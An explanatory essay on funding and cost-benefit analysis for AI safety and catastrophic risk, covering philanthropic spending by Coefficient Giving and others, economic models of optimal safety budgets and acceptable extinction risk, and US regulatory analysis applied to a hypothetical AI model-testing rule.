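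In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking says that a shortage of staff time is the main thing holding the team back. If so, the team should compare grants by the good they do per hour of work as well as per dollar. For example, a $20 million grant that takes 200 hours to assess might do half as much good per dollar as a $1 million grant that takes 100 hours, but it would do five times as much good per hour.

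Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI that could match people across most kinds of work. It no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its views on those rest mostly on old research. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) also removed global priorities research from the main list, along with two other broad ways of helping people solve problems. 80,000 Hours still values this work, but had always found it hard to rank against the problems that work like this is meant to help solve.

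80,000 Hours openly says that it ranks AI first partly because it assumes that very capable AI may arrive soon, that future generations matter, and that it's worth backing projects that may well achieve nothing. Without these assumptions, factory farming and global health would move up the list, and global health might rank first for someone who also gives no weight to animals. But someone who cares only about people alive today, and who expects transformative AI by 2030, could plausibly still put AI and pandemics first.

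### How much money goes to AI safety

Coefficient is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical research, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Technical safety research received $46 million of the 2024 total and $157 million of the 2025 total. Coefficient is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

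The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, has figures for the rest of the field. Its entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Even so, the estimate of less than $100 million a year that Shulman and Thornley used is clearly out of date.

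Whether AI safety is still neglected depends on the comparison. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts philanthropic spending at about $1 billion a year for pandemic prevention and $6–10 billion for climate change, so AI safety, at $1.8 billion, may already receive more than pandemic prevention. But it also estimates that only about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. And $1.8 billion is less than 1% of the lowest yearly budget that Charles Jones calculates for the United States alone, in a paper summarised in the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025).

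If spending really has more than tripled in a year and returns are logarithmic, an additional dollar now does less than a third as much good as one did in 2025. Other changes may partly offset this. Coefficient says that more capable models have made useful safety experiments easier to run, which would raise tractability.

Much more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, though many employees can't sell most of their shares until next spring. Nobody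 knows how much will go to AI safety, but 5% of the $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, enough to double the field again.

A donor who expects this has a reason to give now, while the field is smaller. Coefficient adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. Stan warns that the new money will make independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly dependent on how much those companies are worth.

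### Dividing the budget among worldviews

Ranking by good done per dollar requires a single measure of good, and a funder may not have one. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) compares charities that prevent malaria with campaigns to free hens from cages. The best malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns could spare 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen's life became 25% better for two years, each dollar would provide the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a hen's year matters a hundredth as much, they do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they do none.

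Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, didn't want to commit its whole budget to one set of moral and factual assumptions. The organisation has instead practised worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several such sets. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, focused on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals.

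One argument for splitting a budget across worldviews relies only on expected value and diminishing returns. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, one of which offers five times as much good as each of the others, and assumes that spending ten times as much on any one of them does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget produces 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others, an equal split yields 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units, while putting everything into the best worldview yields 2 × 5 = 10.

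If returns diminish at this rate throughout, the total is highest, at about 15.7 units, when the best worldview gets 53% of the money and the others get just over 5% each, rather than when the money is split equally. Karnofsky recognises that there is no longer a case for spreading the money if one worldview is thousands of times better than the rest.

In another argument, people with different values don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will support everyone's favourite causes until returns fall off. On Karnofsky's assumptions, the rich person would lose only about half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, and the others would gain far more by theirs.

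Coefficient now relies most on a third argument, that some worldviews can't be compared on a common scale. Someone who values close ties between people alive today and someone who adds up welfare over millions of years may disagree about what kind of thing matters, not just how much it matters. Coefficient therefore sets budgets according to how credible it finds each worldview overall.

It admits that this approach "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". The lost impact can be large. Coefficient Giving recently raised its 2026 commitment to the global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. A donor who gives hens a hundredth of the weight of people, and who trusts Karnofsky's old figures, would think much of this money could have done far more good elsewhere, as would someone convinced that AI may soon kill everyone.

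Coefficient also has no formula for setting the shares, which makes its decisions hard for outsiders to check. But dividing the budget keeps Coefficient from spending all of it on the basis of one speculative argument. The approach suits a funder with billions of dollars better than someone with $5,000, who won't run into diminishing returns. Coefficient agrees that smaller donors can reasonably pick one area.

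### How rankings go wrong

A reviewer can easily count scale twice. She might call control research highly tractable because even slight progress could save thousands of lives, but the scale figure already includes those lives. If she raised tractability fivefold for this reason, the research in the example would seem to prevent 2,000 deaths per $1 million instead of 400. Defining a problem broadly for one factor and narrowly for another causes a similar error. If she counted deaths from every kind of pathogen but only the money spent on DNA screening, screening would look much better than it is.

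Even with consistent definitions, narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health, for example, because global health also includes less promising work. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out that a crowded field may still contain a good project that nobody is funding, so a low rank for the field is a poor reason to reject the project.

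Past success can also be a bad guide to what more funding will achieve. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination, which could save a life in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s for about $300 in today's money. Large organisations have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes now open to donors cost about $3,000 per life. Similarly, a group that tests AI models might find 40 serious flaws with its first $2 million and only four more with its next $2 million. After the first $2 million, its record would be 20 flaws per $1 million, but a new donor would be funding the discovery of only two per $1 million. Past results can also understate the value of more funding, since very small fields sometimes have increasing returns.

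Funders may favour whatever they can measure. The training programme MATS, which Coefficient has supported since 2019, reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This figure is useful, but some of those alumni would have done so anyway, and it doesn't measure how much safer their work has made anyone. A funder who insisted on rigorous proof of results in advance would have to reject nearly all research and advocacy. Habit may also lead funders to favour their existing programmes, which an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review compares to the streetlight under which someone looks for lost keys.

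Still, funders who ignore measurement can do damage. Scared Straight, an American program that took young offenders to see life in prison, spread to more than 30 states because it seemed to work. Studies later found that it probably made participants commit more crimes, and one public agency estimated that each dollar spent on it caused over $200 of harm.

AI safety grants can do harm by speeding up dangerous capabilities. Suppose, as in one of Bostrom's examples, that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Launching a week earlier then adds about 0.04 percentage points of risk, or 3.2 million expected deaths. The earlier launch could save at most the roughly 1.2 million people who would otherwise have died that week. A grant that prevented a million expected deaths through better safety methods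 would therefore do more harm than good if it also brought the launch forward by a week.

Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who provide most of Coefficient's money, gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 through their foundation. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Both companies emphasised safety at the time, and both now build some of the most capable models in the world. The money may have helped more careful developers get ahead of less careful ones, or it may have sped up the race. Nobody can tell which from the amounts alone, because the effect depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals would have done without the money.

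## Putting a money value on lower catastrophic risk

A funder can rank projects to decide where to spend the next dollar, but needs another method to decide how much to spend in total. A finance ministry has to weigh AI safety against hospitals, roads and lower taxes, so it needs to know what a lower risk of catastrophe is worth in money. The usual starting point is the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. Researchers using similar values for a life have arrived at American budgets as low as $40 billion a year and as high as several trillion.

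### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, or five-ninths of the world's population. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

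The benefit of prevention depends on how far a government can lower the risk, not on this 1%. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, or 181,500 fewer expected deaths among 330 million people. The table shows the rest of the calculation, first with their cautious inputs and then with ones they find more reasonable.

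| | Cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in ten-year risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 181,500 | About 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Benefit before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit after discounting | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
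| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

The less cautious ratio is about twelve times higher. The higher value of life multiplies it by 1.7, the lower discount rate by 1.5, and the larger cut in risk, which is the input with the least evidence, by five. To defend the cautious estimate of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that all fit what we know about ours. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but gives a sceptic no new reason to believe it. On the cautious inputs, the package needs to cut the risk by about 0.06 points to be worth its cost.

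The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of healthy life. Health economists often use $50,000, a figure that dates from the 1990s. Shulman and Thornley update it to $100,000, which puts their cautious estimate of the benefit at $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the old value, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. But both estimates exclude the lives of foreigners and the benefit of preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

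Very little of the package concerns AI, so the ratio of 20 does not measure the return on AI safety. The listed costs add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of the listed costs is for pandemics, including $122 billion for the wastewater monitoring network. Nuclear risk and AI get up to $10 billion each. The pandemic measures might pay for themselves without preventing any global catastrophe. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost per year.

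The AI part therefore has to be assessed separately. With the cautious inputs, $10 billion of research on safety and governance is worth paying for if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction to anyone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate. Someone who thinks the research does nothing, or speeds up dangerous systems, will still oppose the spending.

### Why later deaths count for less

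Discounting converts a future benefit into its value today. At a rate of 7%, $1 million in ten years is worth $1 million divided by 1.07¹⁰, or about $508,000, because someone who invested that sum at 7% would have $1 million by then. The other usual justification for discounting is that people prefer to have good things sooner.

The choice of discount rate matters moderately over ten years and enormously over a century. US agencies have used rates from 2% to 7%. Over ten years, the cautious figure of $1.27 trillion falls to $945 billion at 3% and $646 billion at 7%. Over a century, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing seven deaths a hundred years from now at 2%, 19 at 3%, or 868 at 7%.

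People's behaviour doesn't settle which discount rate to use. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while macroeconomists typically use about 5%. At 33%, Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion would be worth only $73 billion, too little for a government to buy the package.

The two economists also argue that the risk of extinction is a reason to discount the future. A selfish person has the same reason to enjoy things now whether she might die alone or along with everyone else. But someone who cares about her family has less reason to hurry if she expects her children and grandchildren to outlive her, which extinction would prevent. So the more likely people think extinction is, the less they should want to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

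If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every year, it can expect to last 100 years, and cutting the chance to 0.9% adds 11 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, humanity can expect to last only ten years, and cutting it to 9.9% adds about five weeks. Prevention adds less time in the second case because something else will probably kill everyone soon. This effect depends on the danger continuing year after year. If AI is a one-time danger and life afterwards is fairly safe, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same whether it starts at 5% or 20%. The paradox also describes how people would behave in a model, and no one has shown that reading about AI risk makes anybody save less.

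### How much would an ideal budget be?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend, rather than whether a given package is worth its cost. In the model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and safety. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the more people have spent on safety, the lower the chance that it does. She should keep spending on safety until the last dollar of consumption she gives up is worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival it buys.

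This condition leads to a short formula for the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Jones first fills in the formula with deliberately low numbers, 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. The 0.01 means that if everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01% of its current level, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. The 180 is the value of a life, $10 million, divided by average yearly consumption, $56,000.

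The full model allows for diminishing returns and for part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. Its main inputs have very different kinds of support.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% | Judgement, set below the 5–10% medians in a survey of AI researchers |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% | Assumption |
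| Share of that part removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | Assumption |
| Value of remaining life | 180 years' consumption | 90–270 | Evidence from small risks |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5–20 years | Judgement |

With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population as large as today's. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs and was at least 1% in 65% of them.

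In 33% of runs, the best budget was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Making the baseline risk ten times smaller, or the spending five times less effective, is enough to bring the best budget to zero. Such simulations show how the best budget varies with the inputs, but not how likely it is to be zero in reality. If Jones had drawn effectiveness from 0–20% instead of 0–99%, more runs would have given zero, and there is no data to determine which range is right.

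### A problem with the 15.8%

The baseline result fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 a person. In Jones's model, this lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. By Jones's own figure, a person would pay $100,000 to remove the whole 1% risk, so the recommended budget costs more than that would be worth and removes only a third of the risk.

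The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending in units of ten years' income, so a year's GDP counts as a tenth of a unit. But it sets the value of remaining life at 180 units, which is right only if a unit is one year's income. In ten-year units, the value should be 18. With that change, the short formula gives 0.18% of GDP instead of 1.8%, or about $54 billion a year for a GDP of $30 trillion. In the full model with the same correction, the first dollar of safety spending buys about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best baseline budget is zero. The simulations have the same mismatch, so their 8.1% average is also too high.

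Zero isn't a reliable answer either, because it depends on a pessimistic guess about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. At that rate, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion would lower it by less than 0.005 percentage points. They assume a reduction of 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much, and think 0.5 is a better estimate. Some of the gap is reasonable, since their package covers three kinds of catastrophe and Jones considers one. Most of it comes from different assumptions about how effective spending is, which neither side has measured.

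Jones's curve also assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the thousandth billion. In a field with perhaps a thousand specialists, the early money could easily be far more effective than the curve implies, because it would pay for obvious experiments that nobody has had time to run. If so, a budget in the billions could be an excellent investment even if one in the trillions would be a waste.

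In slides from August 2025, Jones makes a more modest claim, that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Ten years of this would cost $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, and before discounting, the spending would have to prevent 100,000 expected American deaths to break even, which means lowering a 1% risk of extinction to 0.97%. Many people who work on AI safety would consider that worthwhile. But Jones ends the slides by asking which strategies would work, which a treasury would want to know before funding them.

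In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, another economist, Lashkari (2025), questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI. If the best measure is to slow development, the main cost is lost growth, which doesn't appear in a safety budget. Lashkari also doubts Jones's comparison with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, because people could see those deaths and knew what they would give up by staying at home. Lashkari suggests a further comparison with US spending on climate change, which is about 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

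### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits, rather than how much they should pay for safety. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows much faster, but there is a one-off risk at the start that everyone dies. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

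| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half as many deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Curvature describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so large gains are always possible. When it is 2, welfare has a ceiling. Jones chooses the scale so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as American data suggest. On this scale an average American's welfare is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would raise her welfare by only a sixth. If her income would otherwise stand still, she should accept at most a one in seven chance of death in exchange for infinite wealth. Ordinary growth would give her part of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

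The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. With a discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1%, a person's future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life at today's value. If AI halves the death rate, that future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The person should accept up to a 25% risk of catastrophe for this gain, even without getting any richer. High risks are acceptable in Bostrom's surgery model for the same reason.

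Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption. With a curvature of 2 and no change in death rates, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because so many people would go on benefiting from longer lives.

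The answer therefore depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which economists disagree about. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that most estimates are above 1. Lashkari points instead to studies finding that the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5–1% for each 1% rise in income, which in Jones's framework implies a curvature of only 0.3–0.8. At that level, any risk short of certain death would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation. Studies of people who earn two or three times as much as their neighbours can't establish what a fiftyfold rise would be worth.

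Growiec and Prettner extended Jones's work in a paper last revised in April 2026. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to allow AI that would raise growth to 30% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if curvature is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2.

These limits are much stricter than Jones's because the paper values being alive much more highly. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With a curvature of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six years' in Jones's paper. If today's consumption were only 47 times that level, the acceptable risk would be about 9%. The 0.28% figure therefore depends mostly on where that level is set, and anyone who cites it as a safety standard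 should first defend that choice.

With a curvature of 1, the paper values a year of life at about 11 years' consumption, which is closer to the American evidence. Growiec and Prettner use this version to calculate what people would pay for safety. They find that removing both a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later is worth at least 10% of consumption every year. To remove a 10% immediate risk, people should give up 87.5%.

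Payments this large are possible because they come out of an economy that AI is making much richer. After ten years of 30% growth, consumption would be about 20 times today's level, so people who gave up 87.5% of it would still have two and a half times what they have now. The figures are what people would pay to remove the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but a high willingness to pay for perfect safety doesn't show that the next billion dollars would reduce the risk much.

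Other extensions change the tradeoff by changing the alternatives. Tom Houlden (2024) took a version of Jones's model in which people use a risky AI for a limited time and then switch it off, and added ordinary growth after the switch-off. In one case, this cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15. Houlden also found that a six-month pause to make AI safer could raise or lower welfare, depending mainly on curvature, the discount rate and how much the pause improved safety.

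Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argued that growth will speed up only once AI can do nearly every task, because the remaining human steps slow down the rest. The dangers could come sooner, since a system that is superhuman only at programming could help someone attack banks or a virology laboratory. If the risks arrive before the economic gains, people should accept less risk than a model with an immediate jump in growth would suggest.

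### From small private risks to a large shared one

All these calculations depend on a dollar value for being alive, and the best evidence for it comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000, such as those that workers accept for slightly higher pay. Scaling up these amounts in proportion to the risk eventually gives absurd results. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk of death. Most people don't have $1 million, and the more they give up, the more each remaining dollar matters to them.

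The size of the error depends on how much risk each person is paying to remove. Suppose someone who consumes $56,000 a year can pay for safety over ten years, and her utility function has a curvature of 2.

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $998 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $359,000 |

Applying the usual value to a risk of 1% is reasonably acceptable if people can spread the payments, but not if they must pay within a year. For a risk of 10%, it doesn't work. Shulman and Thornley's use of the value is fairly safe because their package, which costs about $1,200 per American, lowers each person's risk by 5.5 in 10,000, only a few times more than the risks in the original studies. Whether the total risk is 1% or 10% matters little here, because the package would remove only a small part of it.

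A more serious difficulty is that everyone would face the danger together. A roofer who accepts higher pay for dangerous work expects his wife and children to survive him. We can use his wage to help estimate the value he puts on his own life, but not what he would pay to prevent the deaths of everyone he knows. Jones acknowledges that *The A.I. Dilemma*, like Bostrom's models, treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk. Lashkari raises the same issue about the 2025 paper.

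Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for treating shared and private risks differently. Families can outlast separate deaths but not extinction, so natural selection should have made us more averse to shared risks. This argument doesn't establish how big the difference is. It might also be a poor guide to what we should want, since evolution favours copies of genes and not people's welfare.

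An analyst could ask people what they would pay to prevent a shared catastrophe, but the survey about oil-covered birds shows how unreliable their answers might be. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to count only the deaths, using the ordinary value of a statistical life. If a programme's benefits exceed its costs on that basis, ministers don't need to agree on how much worse extinction would be than the deaths alone.

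## Analysing the costs and benefits of a proposed AI rule

A regulator can use the same value of a statistical life to judge a single rule. Suppose an agency wants outside experts to test the most powerful AI models before developers release them, and expects this to cost $2 billion in today's money over ten years. To find out whether the rule is worth that much, the agency's analysts have to forecast its effects, and they have very little data for AI.

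### The steps of a regulatory analysis

The analyst starts with a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. If developers would carry out 70% of the required tests anyway, the rule causes neither the costs nor the benefits of those tests. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) also advises analysts to separate the effects of the agency's decision from those of the law behind it. If Congress has already made testing compulsory and the agency only chooses how often developers must test, the agency most needs to know what more frequent tests would add.

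The next step is to compare alternatives. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the rule | Cost | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models from the five largest developers | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Test all of the most powerful models | $2 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion |
| Test every model on sale to the public | $6 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |

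All three versions pass a cost-benefit test, but going from the second to the third costs another $4 billion and brings only $2 billion in extra benefits. An agency that analysed only the third version would approve it without noticing that a cheaper one was better. The first version has the highest ratio of benefits to costs, but choosing it over the second would save $1.5 billion and give up $3 billion in benefits.

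The analyst then works out how the rule would produce each effect. Robinson recommends starting with a flowchart that links the rule's requirements to all their possible results. For the testing rule, one branch might run from hiring testers to finding a flaw, fixing it, and making it harder to build a pathogen. Another might run from the same tests to a six-month delay in releasing a harmless medical model. A flowchart can also reveal a missing step. For example, tests may achieve little if a developer can release a model that fails them.

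Analysts also have to be consistent about what they call a cost. Suppose late releases deprive users of $1 billion in benefits. If the analyst adds this to the costs of the second version, the ratio of benefits to costs is 7 to 3, or 2.3. If she subtracts it from the benefits, the ratio is 6 to 2, or 3. Either way, the benefits exceed the costs by $4 billion. Robinson suggests treating what people must put into a rule as costs and what results from it as benefits. The lost $1 billion is a result of the rule, so it would be subtracted from the benefits.

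The analyst then assigns money values to the costs and benefits and discounts those that fall in the future. A testing rule costs money from its first year but might not prevent a disaster until much later, so a high discount rate reduces the rule's estimated benefits more than its costs.

The analyst should also show who benefits from the rule and who bears its costs. A test that costs $1 million is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $2 million. According to Robinson, agencies often skip this step even though it is in their guidance.

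Finally, the analyst describes the effects that nobody can quantify. This part may be long for an AI rule, but Robinson notes that the analyses of many major US rules also lack reasonably complete estimates, and some have no figures for benefits.

### What the US government requires

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews these assessments. Its instructions for analysts are in Circular A-4.

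The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that the new version set a default discount rate of 2%, recommended weighting effects by who receives them, and encouraged analysts to take a global perspective. The Trump administration withdrew it and restored the 2003 text in a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget dates to 12 February 2025. That April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes.

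For a rule against global catastrophes, changing whose lives count matters more than changing the discount rate. The 2003 text uses rates of 3% and 7%. A benefit ten years away is worth about 1.6 times as much at 2% as at 7%. The 2003 text also tells analysts to focus on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. Counting everyone on Earth equally would multiply the number of lives at stake by about 24.

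The administration has also made it easier to repeal rules than to adopt them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes an order that requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one. A testing rule whose benefits far exceeded its costs could still have to wait until its agency found ten others to remove. In October 2025, a memorandum from OIRA's acting head limited the office's review of deregulatory actions to 28 days, or 14 if the agency is repealing a rule it considers plainly unlawful.

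The October memorandum also lets agencies cite some benefits of deregulation, such as more private freedom, without quantifying them, as the former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro points out in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The memorandum still warns that agencies should quantify effects where possible, in a passage quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that an agency that counts freedom without quantifying it should do the same for dignity and equity.

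Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* lists the uncertainty of the forecasts behind the original rule as another consideration in favour of repeal. This could matter a lot for AI, because any forecast of how much a testing rule would reduce catastrophic risk will be uncertain, and a later government could cite that uncertainty as a reason to repeal the rule. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason for repeal, because the rule might also be more effective than forecast.

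OIRA still requires cost-benefit analysis. In 2025 the president extended its review to independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) summarised a proposal to exempt tax and benefit rules from the analysis.

A law can limit how much a cost-benefit analysis affects a rule. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* explains that the Clean Air Act directs EPA to regulate air pollution without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. EPA's decision in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on some of those health benefits therefore didn't change what the act requires. Congress could write an AI law the same way, and the agency would then analyse costs and benefits mainly to inform the public and the White House.

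The voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 didn't have to go through OIRA review because they aren't regulations. If an agency later turned them into binding rules, it would have to estimate what the rules would add to what the companies already do.

### Break-even analysis

How much a testing rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe is the number analysts are least likely to know. In a break-even analysis, they work out how large the reduction would need to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, then ask whether a reduction that large is plausible.

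On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, cutting the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans. A rule that costs $2 billion therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by

0.1 × (2 / 646) ≈ 0.0003 percentage points

or about 1 in 320,000. The rule could also pay for itself by preventing ordinary deaths. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life, it would need to prevent about 141 of them, before discounting.

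The calculation doesn't show that the rule would reduce the risk by 1 in 320,000, even though a reduction that small sounds easy to achieve. The break-even point depends only on what the rule costs and what a lower risk is worth, so a $2 billion rule that did nothing to reduce the risk would have the same break-even point.

To judge the testing rule, the agency needs evidence about how tests would prevent a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe this decade is 0.1%. The rule prevents the catastrophe only if all of the following happen:

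- The rule covers the dangerous model (50%).
- The testers notice the danger (20%).
- The developer then fixes the model or doesn't release it (50%).
- No other developer causes the same disaster anyway (20%).

If each figure assumes that the previous steps have gone well, the rule cuts the risk by 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 in 100,000, which is about three times the reduction it needs to break even. But if the testers would notice the danger only 5% of the time, the reduction is 1 in 400,000 and the rule's costs exceed its benefits. Spending money to find out how often testers miss dangerous abilities could be more useful than refining the estimate of the value of a life.

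The rule could also increase some risks. If it pushed development into countries with no testing and this added 1 in 140,000 to the risk, the net reduction would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 350,000, and the rule would no longer break even.

A low break-even point can mislead a regulator who considers many rules separately. In this example, eliminating the whole 0.1% risk is worth $646 billion, which would justify at most 323 rules costing $2 billion each. If the agency adopted 1,000 of them because a cut of 1 in 320,000 seemed plausible for each, it would spend $2 trillion for a benefit of at most $646 billion. The agency should also check how much risk the rules could remove together.

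The Office of Management and Budget said the 2003 guidance required formal probability analysis for rules that would affect the economy by more than $1 billion. An agency proposing the testing rule might therefore have to defend a range of figures for each step, as well as the break-even point.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California published cost estimates for its privacy rules both before and after it narrowed them. As first proposed, the rules would have made many businesses audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of handling personal data, and let people opt out of automated decisions about things like jobs and loans. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that businesses would spend $3.5 billion in the first year. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) added that the rules would cover about 52,326 businesses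 and that costs would average $1.0 billion a year after the first year.

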